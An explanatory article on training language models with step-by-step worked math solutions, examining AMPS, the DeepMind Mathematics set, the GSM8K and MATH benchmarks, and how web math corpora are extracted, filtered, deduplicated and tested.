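# Pretraining language models on step-by-step worked solutions from educational sources

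## How language models are trained and tested on mathematics

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Most of that text comes from the web, where mathematics makes up only a small share. Some researchers have therefore added exercises with full solutions from Khan Academy, textbooks and tutoring services, hoping that a model trained on many problems solved line by line will get better at solving new ones that way. AMPS, released in 2021, is the best-known collection of such exercises.

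A worked solution to an exercise shows the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he could pick. The solution has two cases. If both marbles are yellow, there is one possible pair. If they differ in colour, there are six, because there are four colours to choose from, so the total is 7.

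An answer key gives only the final answer to each exercise, without the steps. Some large datasets consist entirely of questions paired with such answers. For example, one item in the DeepMind Mathematics dataset asks for 1136975704 divided by −142121963, and the answer is listed as −8. A proof establishes a general statement, such as that n colours always allow n(n−1)/2 unlike pairs, and need not end in a number. An encyclopedia article on combinations would define the term and state the formula, but would not necessarily work through a problem. Here, "general mathematical text" means articles, papers and web pages of that sort, which are not mainly problems with solutions. These categories are hard to separate in practice, since a single textbook chapter can contain all of them.

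### Predicting the next token

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next and turns it into a penalty. The sum of the penalties is the loss:

L = −(sum over t of log p(token t given the earlier tokens))

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a model that was certain of the right token pays nothing. As the probability of the right token falls towards zero, the penalty grows without limit. Take the text "3 + 4 = 7", count each symbol as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

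| Earlier tokens | Next token | Probability | Penalty (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 3 | + | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 3 + | 4 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 3 + 4 | = | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 + 4 = | 7 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The loss is 7.82. Most of it comes from unpredictable tokens, since nothing in the text determines that the sum starts with a 3 and not a 9. Only the last token depends on arithmetic. A model that could not add might give the 7 a probability of 0.10, which would raise the loss to 9.90. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. In this line of text, the only incentive to learn addition is the penalty on the last token, which the formula weights the same as any other.

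### The stages of training

Pretraining applies this procedure to trillions of tokens. Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every stage. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic documents, computer code and other sources (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

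Continued pretraining trains an already pretrained model on more text, usually from one field, with the same loss. Researchers outside the large laboratories often do this by training someone else's finished model on mathematics. When a model's own developers add such a stage, they tend to call it midtraining and use a richer mixture of data from several fields. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and combined high-quality pretraining text with mathematics and code problems, general questions and answers, and examples of instructions. Apple's midtraining was proportionally larger. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), its model was trained on 6.3 trillion tokens and then on another trillion with less low-quality web text and more code and mathematics.

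Midtraining is a small stage of training, but it can have a large effect. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 23.5 on a composite of three mathematics tests after pretraining and 59.8 after midtraining. Researchers can't tell from this gain whether worked solutions helped, because the midtraining mixture changed many things at once. To measure the effect of one ingredient, they need an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps that ingredient and leaves the rest alone.

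A model that has finished these stages but has had no fine-tuning is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning comes next and trains it on example questions with the desired answers. The loss is almost the same as in pretraining. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) writes the fine-tuning loss as a sum of negative log-probabilities over the tokens of the response, given the question, whereas in pretraining the model has to predict the question too. Some fine-tuning also includes the question in the loss. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models with the pretraining objective over all the training tokens. A model can therefore learn from a worked solution in much the same way at either stage, and the stages differ mainly in what other data surrounds the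 solution and how much of that data there is.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For mathematics, the score usually depends on whether the final answer is right. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 is also trained on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

These later stages use far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined, and 37.5 billion for those of SmolLM3, another open model, which was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens. Both totals are less than 1% of the tokens used in pretraining. Developers seldom report a separate figure for reinforcement learning, but *LoopVL* (2026) does. Its model, which handles images as well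 as text, had 16.81 billion tokens of fine-tuning data and 6 million for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning figure is so small partly because it counts only the data set, not the answers the model generates.

### GSM8K and MATH

Nearly every experiment on worked solutions uses the same two benchmarks. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues made by hiring people to write 8,500 grade-school word problems, setting aside about 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides by 16, so each person gets 6.

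The solutions carry small annotations that let a calculator do the arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues used one when they tested their models. Other test suites, including *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), leave the arithmetic to the model, so scores from the two set-ups aren't directly comparable. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain breaking errors. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that 42% of questions are invalid. However, its chart plots precision at 50, which is the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a statistical filter ranked as most suspicious, so the figure represents about 21 questions rather than 42% of the test.

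MATH is a harder set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, including the one about Tom's marbles, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty, and each has a worked solution. Hendrycks and colleagues gave several university students 20 test problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40%. A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90% and missed the rest because of arithmetic errors.

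In 2021, models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, and making them larger seemed unlikely to help enough. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Cobbe and colleagues similarly estimated that reaching 80% on GSM8K would take 10^16 parameters. Four years later, the Olmo 3 base model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 3 × 10^10, scored 43.8% on MATH and 80.6% on GSM8K. Both forecasts had extrapolated accuracy from model size alone, but much else changed, including the training data. Ettinger and colleagues attribute their gains in mathematics over the previous Olmo generation largely to training on more scientific and technical text.

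MATH leaves little room for improvement once a model has been fine-tuned. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons at length before answering scored 95.6% after supervised fine-tuning, under a more generous test set-up than the base model had. Later training raised that score only to 96.2%, but raised its score on the 2025 edition of AIME, a harder competition exam, from 66.2% to 78.1%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are too high to distinguish between models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%. Small base models still have plenty of room to improve on MATH. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter base models Gaperon and Qwen3 scored 8.2% and 51.6%.

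### Scoring a base model

A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a bare question with another question, as an exercise sheet would. Testers therefore put a few solved examples, often four or eight, before the new question. Each example shows its steps and gives its answer in a fixed form, which makes a solution in the same form the most likely continuation. This is called few-shot prompting, and unlike fine-tuning, it does not change the model's parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored 3.0% on MATH with few-shot prompting and 5.6% after fine-tuning.

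Because the examples include their steps, the model also writes steps before it answers. These steps are called a chain of thought, and a model's score can depend heavily on them. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to answer GSM8K problems without steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

A program then picks out the final answer and compares it with the correct one. For GSM8K the rule can be crude. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) takes the last number in the output and requires an exact match. Checking MATH answers takes more care, since an answer may be a fraction, a matrix or a polynomial. Hendrycks and colleagues had the models put the answer in a box, ignored spaces, and accepted 0.5 for 1/2. The research group Epoch AI tests models on the 1,324 hardest MATH test problems, and its *MATH Level 5* describes three ways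 of comparing answers: matching the characters after some tidying, checking with algebra software whether two expressions are equal, and asking another language model. Epoch AI's prompt requires a last line that begins with "ANSWER:", and a response without that line gets no points, even if the mathematics above it is good.

Scoring only the final answer counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through bad reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues noted, and may count a correct answer as wrong if its form is unexpected. The second error is probably behind one odd entry in the Olmo 3 comparison, where the base model Nemotron Nano 9B scores 82.3% on GSM8K but 4.5% on MATH. No other model in the table has a gap nearly that large. A model that good at word problems probably knows some competition mathematics, so it seems more likely that its answers did not fit the expected format.

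A relative gain in accuracy means little without the two scores behind it, because low starting scores make relative gains look big, and many early experiments with worked solutions started very low. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, that they had pretrained on AMPS. The smallest scored 5.4% on MATH and the largest 6.9%, which they listed as "+28%". That is the gain relative to 5.4%, and the difference is 1.5 percentage points, or 75 more problems out of 5,000. The same 1.5 points on top of 80% would be a relative gain of less than 2%.

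By late 2026 these tests were much too easy for the strongest systems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and Lean's community bodies endorsed the computer-checked proof a day later (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues have replaced the competition problems in their active test suite with questions from new research papers (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. The leading laboratories do not publish their pretraining mixtures, and Stanford HAI counts the most capable models among the least transparent.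 The public evidence on worked solutions therefore comes mostly from small and mid-sized open models, for which GSM8K and MATH are still informative.

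## How Khan Academy exercises became a training collection

Hendrycks and colleagues built AMPS (Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions) to accompany the MATH benchmark. They thought a model might need thorough training in the fundamentals before it could attempt competition problems. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they wrote that the AMPS problems could teach "plug-and-chug calculations", in which a student picks a known formula and puts in the numbers.

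AMPS includes over 100,000 problems from Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, and all of them have full solutions. About 5 million more come from scripts that the team wrote in Mathematica, a commercial program for algebra and calculus, and most of these have only a final answer. Both parts rely on templates, which a program fills with new numbers or expressions to generate exercises. Both use LaTeX for formulas, a typesetting notation in which one half is \frac{1}{2}. MATH uses the same notation, so training on AMPS exposes a model to MATH's format as well as its mathematics.

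### From one template to thousands of problems

The Khan Academy problems fall into 693 types, with an average of about 145 problems each. The easiest types cover adding within 5, and the hardest cover Stokes' theorem. Some types are very narrow. For example, dividing by each number from 1 to 10 is a separate type, so 693 overstates the number of distinct skills.

Khan Academy's staff and teachers wrote exercises in a programmable framework between 2011 and 2016, according to *Projects » Khan Academy*, a list on the developer John Resig's website. The organisation published the framework and the exercises together as open code. Khan Academy's *khan exercises* (2015) describes a set of HTML files, each containing one or more exercises, and a plugin that makes them interactive in the browser. In the framework's documentation, Khan Academy (2011) promised a "seemingly infinite number of practice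 problems" for each exercise.

One of these files covers ratios, and Runestone Academy, a site for interactive textbooks, has a copy of its text. The question begins with a sentence full of gaps, which leaves the school subject open and gives the class a "girl to boy ratio" of RATIO_GIRLS to RATIO_BOYS. When a student opens the exercise, the program picks a school subject, draws three random numbers and calculates the rest from them. Hendrycks and colleagues print one finished problem from this template, and its numbers show what the program must have drawn:

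| Quantity in the template | How the program sets it | Value in the AMPS problem |
|---|---|---|
| Girls in the ratio | random, from 2 to 10 | 9 |
| Boys in the ratio | random, from 2 to 10 | 6 |
| Number of groups | random, from 2 to 5 | 4 |
| Girls in the class | girls in the ratio × groups | 36 |
| Boys in the class | boys in the ratio × groups | 24 |
| Students in the class | girls + boys | 60 |

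The template has four versions of the question. Two give the number of girls or boys and require the other, and two give the size of the whole class. In the AMPS problem, a history class has 60 students with a girl to boy ratio of 9 to 6, and the student has to find the number of boys. The program uses the same numbers in the answer and in the hints, which a student can reveal one at a time. AMPS joins the hints into one solution. Here, a set of 15 students has 9 girls and 6 boys, so a class of 60 has 4 such sets and 24 boys.

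The program works backward from the solution to the question. It chooses 4 groups and multiplies to get 60 students, so the division always gives a whole number. It draws the two sides of the ratio separately, so the problem has a ratio of 9 to 6 where a teacher would probably write 3 to 2. The solution gives the result of dividing 60 by 15 but doesn't show the division.

The ranges in the table allow 9 × 9 × 4 = 324 sets of numbers, and the four questions bring that to 1,296 problems. The same file has a second template, about distances on a map, which adds another 1,800. One file can produce about 3,000 problems even without varying the school subject, while AMPS has about 145 problems for a typical type.

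All versions of a question have the same wording. After training on a few of them, a model should predict the fixed words almost perfectly, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from the numbers. The 9, 6 and 60 in the question are arbitrary, but the 15, 4 and 24 in the solution follow from them, so the model can reduce its loss on those by learning each small calculation. An answer key would include only the 24, without the two intermediate results.

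Templates also make the arithmetic reliable, because a program calculates every number. Collections that people write or annotate by hand can be much less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues mention MathQA, a set of word problems in which an earlier analysis found that the formulas for 27% of the problems did not match the stated answers. But a mistake in a template, such as a badly worded hint, will appear in every problem it generates.

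### The Mathematica scripts

Hendrycks and colleagues added the Mathematica part to make AMPS larger. They wrote 100 scripts by hand, each on a different topic, and ran each one about 50,000 times. The topics include conic sections, eigenvalues, the Chinese remainder theorem and the surface geometry of polyhedra. Because Mathematica can manipulate exact fractions, logarithms and trigonometric functions, the scripts can go beyond whole-number arithmetic. Only 37 of the scripts write out the steps of a solution.

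The one script that Hendrycks and colleagues print in full, which they call a simple one, belongs to the other 63. It generates problems about the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, the largest polynomial that divides both without a remainder. For each problem the script does the following:

1. It chooses how to round coefficients. In 80% of cases they are whole numbers, and otherwise they are multiples of a half, a third or a fifth.
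2. It builds a polynomial q with between one and six terms and a polynomial p with between one and three, using random coefficients from −5 to 5. If either comes out as zero, it tries again.
3. With a probability of one half, it replaces p by the product of p and q.
4. It calls Mathematica's built-in function for the greatest common divisor and saves the question and the answer in a text file.

Suppose the script draws q = x + 2 and p = x − 3 and multiplies them to get x² − x − 6. The file will contain a question asking for the greatest common divisor of x² − x − 6 and x + 2, followed by the answer, x + 2. A worked solution would divide the first polynomial by the second. Subtracting x(x + 2) from x² − x − 6 leaves −3x − 6, which is −3(x + 2), so the remainder is zero and x + 2 divides both. The script writes none of these steps, so a model trained on the file has to predict the answer immediately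 after the question.

The third step also leaves a shortcut. In half the files, the first polynomial is a multiple of the second, so the answer is the second polynomial, up to a constant factor. In the other half, the two polynomials are unrelated and seldom share a factor, so the answer is usually 1 or another constant. A model could do well by learning to tell these cases apart, without the general method that students learn.

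The settings produce many repeats too. In about 2,800 of the 50,000 files, or one in 18, both polynomials have a single term and are therefore plain numbers. The numbers are whole in about 2,200 of those files, and the script can make at most 200 different questions of that kind, so each one appears about 11 times on average. The figure of five million problems is therefore a count of files, and the number of different problems must be lower. Other scripts may well produce fewer repeats. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one on derivatives that mixes dozens of functions.

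### How many examples show their steps

Khan Academy supplies only about 2% of the problems in AMPS. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained their models, they included the Khan problems five times as often and halved the Mathematica part. The table gives rough totals for one pass through the data, assuming that all 100 scripts produced the same number of problems and that the halving affected them equally.

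| Part of AMPS | Problems | Examples in one training pass | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy, all with steps | 100,000 | 500,000 | 17% |
| 37 Mathematica scripts with steps | 1,850,000 | 925,000 | 31% |
| 63 Mathematica scripts without steps | 3,150,000 | 1,575,000 | 53% |
| Total | 5,100,000 | 3,000,000 | |

Khan Academy supplied one example in six, and a little under half of all examples had step-by-step solutions. Those examples probably made up a larger share of the tokens, because solutions are longer than answers. For example, the ratio problem and its solution take up about 400 characters, while a file from the polynomial script has fewer than 100.

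The share may have been lower than this, because Hendrycks and colleagues write that AMPS has "hundreds of thousands" of step-by-step solutions, whereas the table implies almost 2 million. They may have understated the number, or the 37 scripts may have produced fewer problems than the others. Either way, AMPS mixes worked solutions with answer keys, so an experiment that adds the whole collection to a model's training data can't separate their effects.

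The upsampling is a slightly odd choice for templated exercises, because repeating a problem five times gives the model the same numbers each time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Khan Academy's code can regenerate the exercises, so they could have produced new problems from the same templates, at least for types with enough possible variations. The ratio exercise has thousands of possible variations.

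### Why 23 gigabytes is misleading

Hendrycks and colleagues give the size of AMPS as over 23 gigabytes and compare it with the 16 gigabytes of text used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018. But AMPS contains only about 0.7 billion tokens, or about 137 per problem. At three or four characters per token, the whole collection comes to between 2 and 3 gigabytes of text.

The two figures differ by a factor of about nine. Dividing 23 gigabytes by 5.1 million problems gives about 4,500 characters per problem, over ten times the length of the ratio problem and its full solution. Few problems in AMPS can be that long.

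The collection's reported size is probably due to the way computers store small files. Most file systems allocate disk space in blocks of 4,096 bytes, so a file of 90 characters takes up as much space as one of 4,000. The polynomial script saves every problem as a separate text file. If the other scripts do the same, 5 million files would occupy at least 20.5 gigabytes. Longer files and the Khan Academy problems could easily account for the rest. This is an inference, since Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how they measured the size, but anyone who has unpacked the collection could check it by comparing the files' total length with the disk space they use.

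If the inference is right, BERT's training data has several times as much text as AMPS. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained the more recent Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 8,000 times as many as AMPS would have.

### The DeepMind Mathematics set

The answer-only DeepMind Mathematics set is older and larger than AMPS. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, based it on a national school curriculum up to the age of 16. They left out geometry because the questions had to be plain text, and added some harder algebra. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019) reports that the set has 56 modules with 2 million training questions each. That makes 112 million questions, about 22 times as many as in AMPS. Questions have at most 160 characters and answers at most 30.

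Saxton and colleagues considered paying people to write the problems but generated them with a program instead, because a program can produce far more questions and makes it easier to control their difficulty and guarantee correct answers. Purely random questions turned out to be poor, because a random arithmetic expression often evaluates to zero or a huge number, and a random pair of equations rarely has whole-number solutions. For most modules, the program therefore picks the answer first and builds a question to fit it, much as Khan Academy's ratio template does.

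One question from the set gives the equations −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372 and asks for r. The solution is r = 4 and c = −37. A program that starts from these two values only has to choose the coefficients and calculate the right-hand sides. A student has the harder job of solving the equations. The second equation gives c = 93 − 32.5r, and substituting this into the first gives 2511 − 919.5r = −1167, so r = 3678 ÷ 919.5 = 4. The set contains the equations and the answer, 4, but not the steps between them.

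Saxton and colleagues also chained modules together, so that the result of one calculation becomes the input to the next. A question might define two functions, combine them and then ask for the value of a third. These problems take several steps to solve, but the data gives only the final result, which makes the set a useful contrast with worked solutions.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several advantages of AMPS over the DeepMind set. AMPS has several hundred types of exercise, compared with a few dozen in the DeepMind set, and it covers logarithms and geometry. DeepMind's module on derivatives deals only with polynomials and gets its variety from the coefficients. AMPS also uses LaTeX, whereas the DeepMind set writes x² as x**2. These advantages hold best for the Khan Academy part of AMPS. The 63 Mathematica scripts that don't generate steps produce the same kind of data as DeepMind's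 modules, and the polynomial script also gets its variety from random coefficients.

Saxton and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness of generated questions is that their wording hardly varies. They thought it implausible that a model trained on their data would do well in a real school exam, where questions are phrased in many ways. Khan Academy's word problems are closer to real exam questions because teachers wrote many of them, but each template still has only a few sentences of its own.

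### Who may use the exercises

Hendrycks and colleagues released AMPS under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice is kept. They defended the Mathematica part by comparing the program to a calculator, whose maker has no copyright in the sums it works out. For the Khan Academy part, they pointed out that the exercise framework has an MIT licence, so they only had to credit the source. As a fallback, they appealed to fair use, the exception in American copyright law for purposes such as scholarship and research.

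Khan Academy applies the MIT licence to the framework but not to the exercises, a distinction also made in the 2011 documentation. The exercises have a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution, forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms. AMPS consists of problems and hints, which belong to the exercises, so releasing them under a licence that allows commercial use seems to conflict with those conditions. That leaves fair use as the main defence of the Khan Academy part.

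The DeepMind set avoids this problem because the researchers generated its questions with their own program. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open software, lists it as *mathematics_dataset* under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

Khan Academy has since become stricter about AI. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 30 January, forbid users to scrape the site or to use any of its content to develop, train, fine-tune, test or align AI models. The same rule appears in its help pages. The ban has no exception for research, and because it covers testing, it would also rule out turning the exercises into a benchmark.

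It is less clear whether the ban covers the old exercise code. The terms apply to the organisation's websites, apps and downloadable content, but the code has its own licence notice. A Creative Commons licence also cannot be withdrawn from people who already have the material. A research team could probably still generate problems from the old files for non-commercial work, but it could not easily update the collection, because Khan Academy no longer writes new exercises in the old framework. Its content experts now write questions one by one and store them in the organisation's own database. To get those questions and their solutions, a team would have to copy them from the site, which the terms forbid.

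## Collecting worked solutions from textbooks, forums and the web

Hendrycks and colleagues could generate exercises from Khan Academy's code because the organisation had published it. Most worked solutions have no such code and are found in textbooks, forum threads and web pages meant for human readers. To train a model on them, a team has to find the right pages, convert them to plain text, discard the poor ones and remove duplicates.

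Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MathPile*, describe each of these steps for a collection of about 9.5 billion tokens, over 13 times as many as in AMPS. It has six sources:

| Source | Documents | Tokens (millions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 343,830 | 8,324 | 88.1% |
| Web pages | 75,142 | 615 | 6.5% |
| Stack Exchange | 433,751 | 253 | 2.7% |
| Textbooks and lecture notes | 3,979 | 187 | 2.0% |
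| Wikipedia | 22,795 | 60 | 0.6% |
| ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs | 23,839 | 8 | 0.1% |

In MathPile, worked solutions are most likely to appear in the textbooks and in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. These two sources supply less than 5% of the tokens, so the corpus is mainly general mathematical text.

A language model wrote most of the documents in the textbook row. Wang and colleagues searched the web by hand for freely accessible books and found 38 school textbooks, 369 university textbooks and 467 sets of lecture notes, 874 documents in all. They then added 3,889 model-written "synthetic textbooks". After they removed duplicates, 3,979 documents remained, so at least 78% were synthetic. The synthetic share of the tokens is probably smaller, since real textbooks tend to be long.

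Stack Exchange users vote on questions and answers. Wang and colleagues kept questions with a score of at least 5, and answers that scored at least 5 or at least as high as the answer the questioner had accepted. This left 435,129 answers to 267,919 questions, and many questions have more than one answer.

### Finding the mathematical pages

Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds more than 200 billion pages, and less than 1% of its content is mathematical. Checking every page carefully would take too much computation, so teams start with a quick test. Wang and colleagues looked for 11 common LaTeX commands together with the "$$" sign that often surrounds a formula. They found 76,444 pages this way in web collections that others had already cleaned.

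The rule misses worked solutions that contain no LaTeX, such as a page that explains in ordinary characters why 60 ÷ 15 = 4. Solutions at the level of GSM8K are often written this way.

In *OpenWebMath*, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) instead filtered Common Crawl with a series of tests. Their program first looks for signs of mathematical formatting in a page's code, such as the word "mathjax", and then for the 100 most popular LaTeX symbols. If it finds neither, a small classifier estimates whether the plain text is mathematical, so solutions written in ordinary characters can still be included. The finished dataset has 14.7 billion tokens.

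Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tried using a classifier to find mathematical pages for *Nemotron-CC-Math*, but abandoned it because every attempt to catch more of them also let in many irrelevant ones. They instead took the web addresses listed in four earlier datasets, including OpenWebMath, and fetched the original pages from 98 Common Crawl snapshots between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 229.5 million pages. This method excluded any page that was missing from all four datasets.

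### Extracting text without breaking the formulas

Many websites display formulas with MathJax, a program that runs in the reader's browser. Page authors type LaTeX between markers such as dollar signs, and MathJax turns it into formulas when the page loads. Common Crawl stores pages without running such programs. An extraction tool therefore receives the raw LaTeX and has to detect where each formula begins and ends, and every site can choose its own markers.

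Paster and colleagues wrote a tool that searches a page for MathJax's settings, reads the markers from them and treats everything between the markers as LaTeX. They found other ways that pages store formulas by looking for pages containing \frac, the command for a fraction. Some sites show formulas as images and put the LaTeX in the image's web address. Others use WordPress plugins or MathML, a separate markup language for formulas.

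General extraction tools work well on news articles but drop or garble many mathematical formulas. This does more damage to worked solutions than to most text, because each line depends on the one before. If x² comes out as x2, the next line no longer follows, and the model trains on a false step.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in Wikipedia articles. They first converted the articles with a tool that damaged the LaTeX, and later switched to one that kept it intact. They then continued pretraining Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on different versions of the text.

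| Wikipedia text added | Tokens trained on (billions) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.38% | 10.08% |
| Sample, uncleaned | 0.55 | 41.92% | 6.28% |
| All, uncleaned | 2.18 | 32.30% | 4.48% |
| All, cleaned, LaTeX broken | 0.23 | 47.15% | 8.58% |
| All, cleaned, LaTeX repaired | 0.18 | 49.96% | 9.96% |

Repairing the LaTeX raised MATH from 8.58% to 9.96%, or 69 more problems out of 5,000, and GSM8K from 47.15% to 49.96%. The model had scored 10.08% on MATH before training on any of this text, so the repair only undid the damage from the broken formulas there. On GSM8K, the model ended 2.6 points above where it started. The uncleaned text lowered scores far more, and training on more of it made them worse. Wang and colleagues give a single score for each version, so chance may account for part of the smaller differences. The test also used encyclopedia articles, so it concerns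 the effect of intact formulas in general. When they trained the same model separately on AMPS and on each of their other sources, AMPS gave by far the worst results of these.

NVIDIA's team extracted text in two stages. Lynx, a text-only browser, laid out each page roughly as a reader would see it. Phi-4, a Microsoft language model with 14 billion parameters, then removed menus and other clutter, converted all formulas to LaTeX and corrected typos, so the model lightly rewrote the text.

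Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 score 100 pages that appear in their dataset and in three earlier ones. Their dataset scored highest for preserving formulas, with 2.55 out of 3 against 1.85 to 2.31 for the others. It scored 2.44 for faithfulness to the original, below two of the others (2.59 and 2.63). They attribute this to Phi-4 compressing or rewriting some details, which in a worked solution could include a step. GPT-5.1 also treated the Lynx text as the original, which may have favoured their dataset because it started from that text.

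### Filtering and removing copies

Some standard filters fail on mathematics. Language detectors often mistake a page full of symbols for non-English text, so Wang and colleagues lowered the confidence required to classify a document as English from the usual 0.5 to 0.1 for Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. They also dropped documents with under 200 characters and those in which over 80% of the words were not alphabetic. The length rule would remove an exercise with a two-line solution if it had its own page.

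Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues scored pages from 1 to 5 using a classifier from FineMath, an earlier dataset, which gives higher scores for mathematical reasoning at middle and high school level. Pages that scored 3 or more make up the full dataset of 133 billion tokens, and those that scored 4 or 5 form a smaller one of 52 billion.

Much of the text that passes the filter is homework help. The largest source is mathhelpforum.com, with 8.5 million of the 101 million documents, followed by the homework site Jiskha with 5.3 million. Course Hero and Chegg are also among the top 20. Paster and colleagues found that most of OpenWebMath comes from forums where people discuss how to solve problems. Large web collections contain many solutions, but forum threads also include unanswered questions, hints and wrong attempts.

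Copies are a problem because many sites republish the same pages, seldom with exactly the same text. NVIDIA's team measured the similarity of two pages by cutting each into all its strings of 24 consecutive characters. The similarity S is the number of strings that the pages share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, so the team used a method called MinHash. It gives each page 20 fingerprints, each made from 13 random functions, and flags two pages as copies if any fingerprint matches. A single function agrees on two pages with probability S, so a whole fingerprint matches with probability S^13. The chance that at least one of the 20 matches is therefore

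P = 1 − (1 − S^13)^20

This gives a pair of pages a 3% chance of being flagged at a similarity of 0.6, 68% at 0.8 and 99.7% at 0.9. The method therefore finds near-copies reliably and seldom flags pages that are only similar.

In mathematics, two nearly identical texts can make different statements. A proof of 1,000 characters contains 977 strings of 24 characters, and changing one exponent changes only 24 of them. The two versions then share 953 strings out of 1,001, a similarity of 0.95, and MinHash would almost certainly flag them as duplicates. Wang and colleagues found that many apparent duplicates in ProofWiki were separate lemmas, proofs or definitions, and they kept them all. Most of the copies they did remove were old versions of the same Wikipedia articles. They and NVIDIA's team also searched for benchmark test problems and deleted the ones they found.

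### Testing the web collections

Paster and colleagues trained small models with 1.4 billion parameters on 14.7 billion tokens each. On easy algebra problems from MATH, the model trained on OpenWebMath scored 5.62%, against 2.81% for one trained on general text. An existing model of the same size, trained on 300 billion tokens of general text, scored 3.93%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 178 problems, of which the three models would have solved 10, 5 and 7. On a set of arithmetic word problems, the existing model beat the OpenWebMath model by 21.80% to 16.67%. Differences this small are weak evidence of which data is better.

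NVIDIA's ablation used a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters, which the company had already trained on 9 trillion tokens. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues continued its training on a mixture in which one mathematical dataset made up 30%, and changed only that dataset between runs. They trained for 100 billion tokens with the smaller datasets and 300 billion with the larger ones. They compared their own data with OpenWebMath, FineMath and MegaMath, another collection from Common Crawl. The table adds an estimate of how many times each run went through its mathematical dataset.

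| Dataset | Size (billion tokens) | Passes through it | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100-billion-token runs** | | | | |
| OpenWebMath | 14.7 | 2.0 | 29.20% | 71.42% |
| MegaMath-Pro | 15.1 | 2.0 | 34.00% | 73.46% |
| FineMath-4+ | 9.6 | 3.1 | 35.80% | 75.97% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 52.3 | 0.6 | 40.60% | 76.27% |
| **300-billion-token runs** | | | | |
| OpenWebMath | 14.7 | 6.1 | 34.20% | 76.42% |
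| MegaMath-Web | 263.9 | 0.3 | 31.60% | 78.24% |
| FineMath-3+ | 34.0 | 2.6 | 34.60% | 79.45% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 133.3 | 0.7 | 44.20% | 80.06% |

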